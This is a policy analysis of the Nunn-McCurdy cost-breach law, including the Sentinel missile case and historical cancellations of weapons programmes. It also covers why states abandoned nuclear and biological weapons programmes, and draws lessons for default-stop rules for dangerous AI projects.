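After a critical breach, the Pentagon has to find out why costs grew. It also has to estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, of finishing a modified version and of buying something else. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of defence must then terminate the programme unless he or she certifies to Congress that:

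1. The programme is essential to national security.
2. No cheaper alternative would meet the military requirement acceptably.
3. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment considers the new cost estimate reasonable.
4. The programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it.
5. Its management can keep costs under control.

The Congressional Research Service lists only four points because it omits the second, which is arguably the most demanding.

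The Pentagon must restructure a certified programme to address the cause of the overrun. The programme also loses its latest milestone approval, the formal permission to be in its current stage, and until it regains that approval the Pentagon needs special permission to sign new contracts for it. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, if Congress does not receive the report and certification, the Pentagon may not commit money to the programme's major contracts until both have arrived and Congress has then been in session for 30 days.

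The certification can come up to 255 days after a manager first reasonably believes that a critical breach has occurred, or 285 days if the report coincides with the president's budget. The time the law allows, counted from the end of the quarter in which the breach occurred, rose from 97 days in 1983 to 195 by 2016. Pentagon officials defend the delay by saying that early signs of a breach can be wrong and that managers may still be able to cut costs.

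### How often the law has ended a programme

From 2007 to 2015 the Pentagon recorded 24 critical breaches and 13 significant ones. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, concludes from this record that the law isn't working. POGO's *Fact Sheet* calls the Nunn-McCurdy process "a simple box-checking exercise" and counts 37 programmes with breaches since 2007, only four of which ended through that process.

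The conclusion may be right, but POGO's count needs correcting. The 37 are breaches, and they come from 31 programmes, because six appear twice in the Pentagon's list. Thirteen of the breaches were significant rather than critical and should be left out of the denominator, since those programmes never faced termination under the law. The numerator should be three, not four. The Congressional Research Service names four cancellations, but the first, of a naval missile defence system in December 2001, is too early to count. The others are the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, the VH-71 presidential helicopter in 2009 and an army radio system in 2011. That makes three terminations for 24 critical breaches, or one in eight. POGO's figures give a similar rate, one in nine, because its errors almost cancel out.

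Even three may be too high a count. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined an earlier, overlapping period in *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011). Between 1997 and 2009, 47 of 134 major programmes had a total of 74 breaches, 39 of them critical. The Pentagon refused to recertify only two programmes, the naval missile defence system and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. Five others with breaches ended, including the VH-71, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason.

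The VH-71 is a poor example of the 2009 rule because Robert Gates, then secretary of defence, announced in April 2009 that he wanted to cancel it, and the presumption of termination only became law in May. The radio system is therefore the only clear case of a programme ending after the presumption took effect.

Less information is available on breaches since 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 12 critical and 12 significant breaches over ten years beginning in 2012. Five of the critical breaches are also in the earlier list, which leaves about seven from 2016 to 2021, if both lists count breaches the same way. The report mentions no further terminations. The Sentinel missile and MH-139A helicopter programmes also had critical breaches in 2024. Losey's *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach* (2024) attributes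 the helicopter programme's breach to a cut in the number of helicopters.

Breaches have become rarer, averaging 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year over the decade from 2012. Few analysts credit the act for this decline, and better cost estimates, tighter budgets and fewer new programmes may explain part of it.

These rates don't measure how many programmes should have ended. A breach means that an early estimate was wrong, not that the finished weapon will be worth less than the money still needed to complete it. The Virginia-class submarine breached twice and later became one of the US Navy's more admired programmes. Some breaches don't reflect bad management. Suppose an aircraft costs $1 billion to develop and the air force plans to buy 100 at $10 million each, so that the full cost per aircraft is $20 million. If the air force decides it needs only 50, the cost per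 aircraft rises to $30 million, which is a critical breach even though the total cost falls by a quarter.

This happened to Excalibur, a guided artillery shell. The US Army cut its order from 30,000 to 6,264 because it expected to need fewer, and the unit cost rose by nearly 200% while the total cost fell by 36%. Congress responded in 2012 by letting programmes keep their milestone approval when a change in quantity was the main cause of the breach. That exception needs careful policing, because managers tend to blame changes in quantity. Managers of the Army's Apache Block III helicopter programme attributed its breach to 56 extra aircraft, but Pentagon cost analysts found that it would have had a critical breach without them.

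Other certifications look like mistakes. In 2016 the Pentagon certified OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, after a critical breach. The Space Force cancelled OCX in April 2026 because it doubted that the system could deliver enough in time. By then, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), development had taken more than 13 years and cost more than $7 billion. The Space Force will improve the existing control system instead. That option may have looked much weaker in 2016, but a certifier is supposed to consider such alternatives. Gates cancelled the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an amphibious troop carrier, in January 2011, some years after the Pentagon had certified it. Breaches may have helped to discredit both programmes, so the law could have more influence than the number of terminations suggests, although it evidently didn't stop either programme quickly.

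### How programmes stay below the line

Before 2006 the Pentagon could avoid a breach by resetting the baseline. If officials raised an aircraft's baseline from the original $100 million to $130 million, the 25% threshold rose from $125 million to $162.5 million, and another revision would raise it again. Congress then required the Pentagon to measure costs against the original baseline as well, so the same aircraft now has a critical breach at $150 million whatever its current baseline. The change put eleven programmes that previously had no breaches in significant breach. In the reports for 2005, the first to use the new rule, 13 of the 17 breaches were against the original baseline.

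A critical breach still allows the Pentagon to revise the original baseline too. If a programme has just doubled in price, its later cost growth can therefore be measured from the higher figure. Of the 47 programmes in GAO's study, 18 breached more than once. A missile-warning satellite programme breached four times and the F-35 fighter three times.

Managers can also change what they buy. The Marine Corps reportedly cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and the programme's manager was open about wanting to avoid a critical breach. Cutting an order usually raises the average cost per unit, as with Excalibur, so this works only if the cancelled units are more expensive than the rest.

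A programme can also fall outside the law. Missile Defense Agency programmes did not report breaches when GAO examined the process in 2011. The law also does not cover the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and urgent purchases. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts planned spending on 23 of the most expensive middle-tier programmes at $49 billion or more. The law does not count the cost of operating a weapon, which is often two-thirds of its lifetime cost, and a badly managed ship can go unreported if the average for its class is acceptable. Two aircraft carriers had overrun by 23% and 24% by 2016 without causing a breach.

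The most common weakness is a first cost estimate that is too low. GAO found that the Pentagon often underestimated development costs, in some cases by 30 to 40%. Gary Payton, an Air Force official, said in 2006 that a low estimate leads to a low budget, companies bid even lower to win the contract, and five to ten years later the real cost turns out to be a multiple of the bid. By then the programme is hard to abandon. More than half of the breaches between 2007 and 2015 occurred after production had begun.

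### Sentinel

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which has been on alert since the 1970s. In September 2020, when the programme entered full development, the Pentagon expected it to cost about $77.7 billion and to be ready in 2029. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had a critical breach. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) reports that it was then on course to cost about $160 billion.

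William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, led the review and certified the programme in July 2024, less than six months after the notification. The Department of Defense announced that a "reasonably modified" Sentinel would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate, and would be several years late. Most of the increase came from the silos, the launch centres and converting them, rather than the missile. LaPlante withdrew the programme's approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it.

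Estimates of the overrun differ. GAO cites a June 2025 estimate of more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion above the initial one, which implies growth of about 37%. The two comparisons must start from different baselines or treat inflation differently, but both increases are well above 25%.

LaPlante argued that the US had to weigh the cost against the risk of failing to modernise its nuclear forces while rivals expanded theirs. If the country needs land-based missiles for another 50 years, he was probably right, since the Minuteman III is well past its intended life. Critics of Sentinel dispute that premise, and would keep some Minutemen in service for longer or rely on submarines and bombers. The certification excludes relying on submarines and bombers, because alternatives must meet a military requirement that the Pentagon itself wrote. Once that requirement calls for a new land-based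 missile, only another such missile is likely to meet it.

LaPlante took office in 2022, so he was not defending his own decision to start full development, and that kind of independence reduces escalation of commitment. But he was not independent of the organisation, because he was the official in charge of buying weapons and answered to a secretary whose department wanted this one.

The breach did not stop the work either. The Air Force suspended some design work on the launch facilities in early 2025, but its *Delivering deterrence* states that critical technical work on both the missile and the launch systems continued throughout the restructuring. In February 2026 the Air Force expected to finish restructuring by the end of the year and to have the first missiles ready in the early 2030s. By September it had assembled a complete test missile in California, and Defense Daily's *Design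 for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reported that in December the Pentagon might restore its approval for full development.

The cost was still uncertain. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that new figures were not ready. The Air Force originally planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but has since decided to dig new ones. It may buy land for them, according to Hadley (2026) in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. On 2 December, Northrop Grumman announced that the Air Force had approved flight tests in 2027. Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* reports that the company has invested more than $2 billion of its own money in the project, which employs over 10,000 people and has 500 suppliers across the country, each represented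 by a member of Congress.

If the Pentagon adopts $140.9 billion as the new baseline and keeps the number of missiles the same, Sentinel's next critical breach will come at about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate.

### Large programmes that did end

American governments have cancelled many expensive weapons programmes without using the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The seven below are among the best known. Because all seven were cancelled, they can illustrate why leaders cancel programmes but not how often they do. Costs are not adjusted for inflation, so the older programmes were more expensive than the figures suggest.

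| Programme | Who ended it | Spent by then | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | President Kennedy, 1961 | About $1 billion | Poor performance, a better substitute, a change of government |
| Pluto nuclear ramjet | Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission, 1964 | About $260 million | A better substitute, danger |
| Safeguard missile defence | Congress, 1975 | About $6 billion | Poor performance |
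| B-1A bomber | President Carter, 1977 | A few billion dollars | Cost, a better substitute, a change of government |
| A-12 attack aircraft | Defence secretary Dick Cheney, 1991 | About $2.7 billion paid to the contractors | Cost, poor performance |
| Comanche helicopter | The US Army, 2004 | About $6.9 billion | A better substitute, cost |
| Future Combat Systems | Robert Gates, 2009 | About $18 billion | Poor performance, cost |

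**Nuclear-powered aircraft.** From 1946 the Air Force wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refuelling. A converted B-36 carried a working reactor on 47 flights in the 1950s, but ordinary engines powered the plane. Engineers never found a way to shield the crew without making the aircraft too heavy. A crash would also have scattered radioactive material. Kennedy cancelled the project two months after taking office. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still remote after 15 years, and by then long-range missiles could do the job.

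Project Pluto developed a reactor for an unmanned missile that would fly low at about three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs along its route. The reactor worked on the ground in May 1964, when engineers in Nevada ran it at full power for about five minutes. The government cancelled the project six weeks later. Ballistic missiles were faster and harder to stop, and Pluto's unshielded reactor would have irradiated friendly countries on its way to the target. Nobody had found a convincing way to test the missile in flight, since one that escaped control could have kept flying for a very long time. Some officials also feared that it would provoke the Soviet Union into building its own.

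Russia eventually built a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik. Western officials linked it to a 2019 explosion that killed at least five people, and in October 2025 President Putin announced a successful long-distance flight. After the United States cancelled its own project, the idea had remained available to other countries for half a century.

The US Safeguard system used nuclear-armed interceptors to protect missile silos in North Dakota. The House of Representatives voted to close it on 2 October 1975, a day after it became fully operational. A treaty limited the US to 100 interceptors at one site, and the Soviet Union could overwhelm those by putting several warheads on each missile. Nuclear explosions overhead might also have blinded the system's own radars. The military still uses one of the radars to watch for missiles and track satellites. Congress closed Safeguard after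 paying for nearly all of it, so a large past expense doesn't make it impossible to stop a project.

**The B-1.** President Carter had criticised the B-1A bomber while campaigning, and he cancelled production in June 1977, when each aircraft was priced at around $100 million. He preferred to arm existing B-52s with cruise missiles, which could be launched from outside Soviet defences. But test flights of the four prototypes continued until 1981. In October of that year President Reagan, who had attacked Carter's defence policy, ordered 100 of a revised version, the B-1B, and the Air Force had them all by 1988. In the terms used for AI projects, the termination Carter ordered turned out to be a four-year pause. The designs, the prototypes and the manufacturer had all survived, and the Air Force still wanted a new bomber.

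Cheney cancelled the A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft, because it was overweight, late and over budget, and nobody could tell him its final cost. He refused to bail out the contractors, who sued. The case lasted until 2014, when the companies agreed to give the Navy $400 million in goods and services. Legal disputes of that length could deter a controller, although most cancellations cost far less. The Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned network of armoured vehicles, drones and sensors, had an estimated cost of $160 billion. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Warns US Taxpayers Could Owe Lockheed Martin and RTX* puts its termination cost at roughly $1 billion, under 1% of that estimate.

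Gates cancelled the vehicles in April 2009 mainly because they had too little protection against roadside bombs like those used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The change of government gave him an opportunity to cancel them but was not the reason, since he had served under President Bush as well as President Obama.

The Army itself chose to end Comanche, its programme to build a stealthy scout helicopter. After 21 years the programme had produced two prototypes, and drones were taking over much of the scouting. Army leaders proposed to cancel it if they could spend the $14.6 billion set aside for it on other aircraft, and the president agreed. Comanche had breached its Nunn-McCurdy thresholds, but the chance to keep the money seems to explain the cancellation better.

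Its successors had similar trouble. The Army started the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter to fill the gap and cancelled it in 2008, one of the few terminations attributable to the act. It then started another scout helicopter and cancelled that in 2024, after spending about $2 billion. After each cancellation, the Army still believed it needed a scout helicopter.

Nobody cancelled any of these seven programmes solely because it was dangerous. Danger counted against Pluto and, to a lesser extent, the nuclear-powered aircraft, but ballistic missiles could also do the job of both. The person who cancelled a programme had usually not started it. Kennedy and Carter were new presidents, and Gates and Cheney had inherited the programmes they cancelled. This is consistent with the case for independent controllers, although newcomers have also let many troubled programmes continue.

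### What an AI law could borrow

Congress has already copied the certification test once, applying the same five points, with small changes of wording, to expensive intelligence systems in another part of the U.S. Code. A legislator who wanted a default-stop rule for AI could easily copy the test again, but it would not work for AI without changes.

The main difficulty is that growing costs are a different problem from growing danger. Officials can calculate a cost overrun from invoices and contracts, even if they argue about the baseline, but they have no comparable measure of danger. An AI project can also become more dangerous while staying under budget, especially if cheaper training makes a more capable model possible. A trigger based on cost would miss that project and might stop a harmless one that overpaid for chips.

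None of the five points covers the harm a programme might do. An official who feared a Chinese lead could truthfully certify that a dangerous model was essential to national security and had no cheaper alternative. A law for AI would also need to require independent evidence that the risk is below a fixed limit. Without that evidence, certifying an AI project would be much harder to defend than certifying Sentinel. If Sentinel was the wrong choice, taxpayers will lose a great deal of money, but the government can still cancel it next year, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

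For the same reason, the timetable would have to be much shorter. A developer working at twice its former speed would make nearly 17 months of progress in 255 days. Sentinel's engineers kept working during the review and the restructuring, which was sensible when the only danger was waste. The law should require an AI project under review for danger to pause at once, because a presumption of termination that takes effect only when the review ends protects nobody while it is under way.

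The certifier also needs to change. POGO would require Congress to approve any programme that continued after a critical breach, or after several. This would take the decision away from the department that wants the weapon and require supporters to win a vote. But legislators have their own interests. Congress closed Safeguard, yet in the 2010s it stopped the Air Force from retiring Global Hawk surveillance drones that the service no longer wanted. Legislators whose districts depended on data centres might protect AI projects in the same way. An independent safety body could first decide whether to certify a project, with Congress able to reject a certification but not to grant one.

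The act's original baseline is one part that would transfer well to AI. A company that can revise its own safety threshold is in the same position as the Pentagon before 2006. A law could require regulators to measure each new model against the limits the company set before starting the project, and forbid changing those limits because a model has crossed them. The law should leave out the provision that resets the original baseline after a critical breach, since an AI project that had just proved more dangerous than expected would then get a looser limit.

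Nunn-McCurdy reviews often come after production has begun. GAO found that successful companies review the case for a new product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have a design that works. The Navy, however, committed more than $3.4 billion to six Constellation frigates before finishing the design, then cancelled four of them in November 2025. An AI project could lease its chips in stages, each dependent on a safety review, so that its leaders would lose less by stopping at any stage.

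The Comanche case suggests making a stop worthwhile for the organisation that has to carry it out. A laboratory would have less reason to fight a shutdown if the government let it keep its staff, its chips and part of its budget for safer work. But it could use the same staff and chips to restart the dangerous project, as the B-1 was restarted under a new president, so an inspector would have to check what it was using them for.

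Having a substitute may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Kennedy could give up the nuclear-powered bomber because missiles already threatened the same targets. For many uses of AI, a narrower or less capable system would be adequate, and a government could make a stop easier by paying for such systems early. But a state that wants superintelligence to get ahead of its rivals has no obvious substitute, and its leaders would need some other reason to give it up.

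## Why states gave up nuclear and biological weapons

Some governments have given up a whole class of weapon, a bigger decision than replacing one bomber with another. A nuclear reversal is a state's decision to slow, halt or give up a nuclear weapons programme. Such programmes resemble high-risk AI projects more closely than helicopter programmes do, because governments ran their nuclear programmes in secret, relied on a few experts and often feared that a rival would finish first.

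### How far the programmes got

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 states known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched a programme, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, nine of the ten still have them. The tenth, South Africa, is the only state to have dismantled its entire arsenal.

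| Furthest stage reached | States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Explored the idea but launched no programme | 14 | None has nuclear weapons |
| Launched a programme but never had a deliverable weapon | 7 | Almost all stopped; Iran is the main exception |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | One gave them up |

Only one of the ten states that finished a nuclear weapon gave it up. Although 22 of the 31 states have no nuclear weapons, 14 of those never launched a programme, so the total makes restraint look more common than it is.

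The totals depend on how researchers define each category. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which is based mainly on Bleek's work, classes a state as considering weapons if its leaders explore whether to seek them, or expand its capabilities without a dedicated programme. A state is pursuing weapons if it has an active programme to acquire them or to gain the ability to build them at short notice. It possesses them once it has a device it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one.

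Many states are close to one of these lines. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) refer to more than two dozen states with an active programme that had a military component. That is well above Bleek's 17, probably because they include states that Bleek classes as only exploring. One announcement of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who has surveyed cases of technological restraint, puts the number of programmes undertaken or considered at about 31 to 38, most of them abandoned.

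A state's intentions are harder to classify than its facilities. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) date Argentina's programme from 1968, when the country began extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, to 1990, but they doubt that Argentina wanted a bomb. In 1973 it turned down a German reactor offer that included the latest technology for enriching uranium, and bought a Canadian reactor instead. Brazil's intentions are also disputed. Carey Sublette, who runs an online archive on nuclear weapons, writes that Brazil's military government began a secret weapons programme in 1978. But Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, the country's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said that building a bomb there "would be stupid" because Brazil faced no threats.

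If Argentina never wanted a bomb, its "reversal" is weak evidence of how to make a determined government stop. Large counts of abandoned programmes probably include several such cases.

### Rewards and threats from outside

Political scientists disagree about why states determined to get nuclear weapons stopped trying. Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2019) argues that the decision depends heavily on outside pressure and offers, mainly from the United States. In this account, a government is most likely to stop if it expects rewards for stopping and sanctions for continuing, and if both sides negotiate knowing that war is possible. The rewards should include something that lets leaders save face. Mehta tested this argument on data covering every state with nuclear weapons activity and found considerable support.

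In a review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Vivek Thangam admired the book but identified two weaknesses. Mehta records sanctions only as present or absent, so penalties on a few individuals count the same as cutting a whole industry off from world trade. She also doesn't examine whether American threats were partly why some states wanted a bomb.

Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, looked for that kind of backfire. The study covered ten policies that weapons-seeking states faced between 1945 and 2012, and checked whether those states had expanded or cut back their enrichment and reprocessing plants, which make the material for bombs, a year later. States expanded them after 23% of the years in which they faced a military threat, compared with 14% of other years. Nuclear sanctions were also followed by slightly more expansion, and by fewer cutbacks (6% against 9%). States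 cut back more often after years with a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement (12%) than after years without one (5%), and limited defence agreements had a similar effect. Foreign aid, which creates no lasting commitment, was followed by fewer cutbacks.

The 23% figure for threats is weak evidence because only 26 country-years in the data included a threat, so it represents just six of them. Other governments also tend to threaten the states that seem most determined to get a bomb, and to sign agreements with states that are already friendly. Measuring the response a year later only partly solves this problem. The outcome measure is also imperfect, since a new plant counts as proliferation even if the state wanted it for electricity.

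Mehta and Petrovics agree that offering states something in return for giving up a weapons programme helps. They disagree about whether threats help, and individual cases are probably more informative on that question than the statistics. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. That precedent suggests that sabotage might not end a rival's AI project.

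### Security, politics at home and norms

Monteiro and Debs think that states acquire the bomb for security, and that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm promise of protection decide they need one. In their later book, they add that a state also needs the opportunity to build it, which means that its own forces or an ally must be able to deter enemies from attacking before the bomb is ready. Protected states therefore don't want a bomb, and weak states that want one because they lack protection can't get it.

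According to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), few theories of proliferation gave such a poor and threatened dictatorship much chance of acquiring nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro can reply that North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul discouraged an attack, but an explanation given after the outcome is known is less convincing.

Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, also emphasises security but mainly credits the United States with creating a political climate that encouraged states to hold back. He warns that some of them were hedging, stopping short of a bomb while keeping the ability to build one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how a country without a bomb can gain influence from the possibility that it will build one, or from doubt about whether it already has.

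Domestic politics is another explanation. Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) argues that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment have more to lose from a weapons programme than leaders who rely on protected industries and nationalism. Lisa Langdon Koch's *Nuclear Decisions* examines how leaders make many separate decisions to speed a programme up or slow it down, relying on the armed forces and nuclear scientists for information about its costs and benefits. Both groups can slant what they report to suit their own interests. The evidence for some of Koch's cases is thin, because few records survive of private advice to leaders such as Stalin. Slanted reports would also be a problem for anyone overseeing an AI project run by people who want to finish it.

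Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed what governments thought a respectable state should do. The treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits the other members not to acquire them. Egeland's *A theory of nuclear disarmament* goes further, concluding that a state disarms only if the weapon is stigmatized and there is open political conflict over it. That is a strong claim to base on four states that gave up weapons. Stigma is also not enough by itself, since Britain and France face the same stigma and have kept their weapons.

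Mattiacci and Jones (2016) complicate all these explanations in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*. They used a multistate model to estimate what makes countries move, in either direction, between conditions such as having no programme, pursuing a weapon and possessing one. Latent capability, meaning the technical ability to build a bomb, made states more likely to pursue and acquire one, but also more likely to reverse course, because restarting later would be easier.

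The same trade-off would apply to an AI laboratory that kept its staff and chips after a shutdown. Mattiacci and Jones also found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. One possible reason is that only the most determined governments start a programme in defiance of a treaty. If so, a ban would help mainly by preventing projects from starting.

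### Sweden stops before a bomb

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, soon after Hiroshima. By 1954 its supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly favoured acquiring them, and military planners later envisaged about 100 small weapons for use against an invading Soviet force. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, was sympathetic at first, but his foreign minister, Östen Undén, and the women's federation of their Social Democratic party were opposed.

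Erlander handled the split by postponing the decision. In 1958 parliament declined to authorise work on a bomb but allowed research into protection against nuclear attack. Engineers kept learning much of what they would need to build a bomb, while opponents had time to organise. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 and ended its remaining weapons-related research over the next few years.

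The cost of Sweden's nuclear weapons programme is hard to separate from that of civilian nuclear power, because Sweden planned to get its plutonium from reactors that would also supply heat and electricity. Still, by the early 1960s many officers, especially in the air force, had realised that a bomb would use up funds they wanted for aircraft and other conventional arms. As with the US Army's Comanche helicopter, the project became easier to give up once the military saw what else it could buy.

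The security explanation is less clear. American Affairs describes how fear of an American withdrawal from Europe led Sweden to consider a bomb. American planners had decided by 1960 that the US should be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, and some Swedish leaders expected such help. But Egeland points out that Sweden gave up its programme while the Soviet Union was greatly expanding its nuclear forces and many doubted that the US would risk a nuclear war for western Europe. Opposition at home and competition for money explain the timing better than any improvement in Sweden's safety.

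Sweden's procedure also helped, because building a bomb required formal approval that a divided party could not give, and the project never went ahead. This worked much like a default-stop rule, although nobody had designed it as one. Its weak point was research on protection against nuclear weapons. In 1985 the Swedish magazine Ny Teknik reported that weapons research had continued for years under the label of protection. A government inquiry later found that the work had stayed within parliament's decision, but studying how a bomb would damage Sweden involves learning a good deal about how to make one.

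### South Africa dismantles six weapons

South African Prime Minister John Vorster approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974. Three years later a Soviet satellite detected a test site in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from the US and other governments made South Africa abandon its planned test. It then secretly built six bombs under Vorster's successor, P. W. Botha. The government hoped that revealing or testing one in a crisis would force Western countries to come to its aid.

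F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and soon decided to end its nuclear weapons programme. In February 1990 he ordered officials to dismantle the weapons, and they had largely finished when the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk didn't tell the public about the programme until March 1993. He put its total cost at less than 800 million rand, or about $250 million at that month's exchange rate. That is under 4% of what the US Army spent on the Comanche helicopter.

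By 1989 the threat to South Africa had receded. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement signed the previous December, and the Cold War was ending. Researchers disagree about how much this mattered, because South Africa faced little danger of a major invasion even before then. Egeland emphasises the effort to end the country's isolation. The foreign ministry argued that disarming and joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would increase national pride by making South Africa a respected member of the international community.

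The government also knew that it would soon lose power. Nate Barksdale, writing for History, describes the dismantling as a pre-emptive step before the first free elections, held in 1994. Many observers suspect that white leaders did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bomb. De Klerk emphasises the changed security situation, and both motives probably played a part.

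De Klerk overruled the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state arms company Armscor, the laboratories that made the bombs, and parts of the military and intelligence services. All had a strong interest in continuing the programme and resisted privately. He was new to the presidency, although he had known about the programme since serving as minister for energy in the early 1980s. Secrecy probably made his task easier, because nobody had told voters that their safety depended on the bomb, and so he did not have to persuade them that they would be safe without it.

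South Africa is the best evidence that a government can give up a dangerous project after completing it. But its leaders faced less danger than before, had much to gain abroad by disarming, and were about to lose control of their nuclear weapons anyway.

### Libya trades away a failing programme

Muammar Gaddafi wanted a nuclear bomb from soon after he took power in 1969. In the late 1990s his government began buying centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and obtained a bomb design. Estimates of the cost usually start at about $100 million.

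By 2003, Libya's technicians had assembled only a few centrifuges and had enriched no significant amount of uranium. That March, as the US prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached Britain and offered to discuss their weapons. In October, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi's government announced on 19 December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks the US was flying equipment out, and some of it went to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

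Supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programs. Diplomats who had dealt with Libya replied that Gaddafi had been trying to end its isolation for years, and in 1999 had handed over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. Sanctions had damaged the oil industry and he wanted foreign investment, which fits Solingen's argument. The timing suggests that fear also contributed. The Libyan case therefore fits Mehta's combination of rewards and threats better than it fits either one alone.

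But Gaddafi was giving up very little. Mehta treats Libya as a country that stuck with a failing programme for decades. If the centrifuges had worked and a bomb had been a year away, the same offer might not have been enough.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was killed that October. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as proof that disarming is a mistake. The episode made later promises to states that give up weapons less credible.

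### Warheads the Soviet Union left behind

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. Thousands of shorter-range weapons went to Russia within months. The three states agreed to give up the rest, and the last warheads left Belarus in November 1996.

Researchers disagree about whether Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were nuclear powers. Our World in Data excludes them because they never had operational control of the weapons. Egeland counts them, arguing that they could eventually have broken the launch codes and that many of the shorter-range weapons in Ukraine and Belarus needed no codes. Both views are reasonable, and the choice determines whether one state or four have given up a nuclear arsenal.

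Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. They had not built or paid for the weapons as independent states, so their leaders had few past decisions to defend, unlike leaders who must stop a costly project of their own. None of the three had a complete industry for making and maintaining warheads, although Ukraine had large missile factories and many nuclear scientists. They could also win recognition, money and security promises by giving up weapons that were expensive to keep. Senator Sam Nunn helped create the American aid programme that paid for much of the dismantling.

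In *The Power of the NPT*, Budjeryn asks whether the treaty influenced these decisions or merely recorded choices the states had made for other reasons. There is some evidence that it had an influence, since a senior Ukrainian official called disarmament "a kind of passport" to the community of civilised nations. In return for Ukraine's disarmament, Russia, the US and Britain signed a memorandum in December 1994 promising to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022.

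### Nixon ends the American biological programme

The US began making biological weapons during the Second World War and kept a working arsenal of several agents, including anthrax, until President Richard Nixon renounced them. In the 1960s the military carried out large trials over the Pacific, which suggested that aircraft could spread disease over very wide areas.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in spring 1969. On 28 May Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one that involved the State and Defense Departments, the intelligence agencies and the president's science adviser. Laird and the State Department wanted to end the offensive biological programme, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep it. The National Security Council discussed the options on 18 November. A week later Nixon announced that the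 US would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The US gave up biological weapons for several reasons. They act slowly and depend on the weather, so commanders could not rely on them in battle. The US could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon said privately, according to his speechwriter William Safire, that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By giving up weapons with little military value, the US made it harder for other countries to justify having them.

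Public anger also put pressure on Nixon. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Egeland links Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons to a growing norm against using disease as a weapon and to criticism of American herbicides in Vietnam. Neither nerve gas nor herbicides are biological weapons, and Nixon kept both, so he may have been trying to relieve pressure over them by giving up the weapon he needed least.

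Nixon also gave a reason that applies directly to AI. He said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. It is hard to know how much this influenced the decision. The military objections were also partly about control, because a weapon that might infect friendly troops is dangerous and useless. Fear of an epidemic probably would not have been enough to make the United States give up biological weapons if they had been vital to its defence.

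The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973, but in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order.

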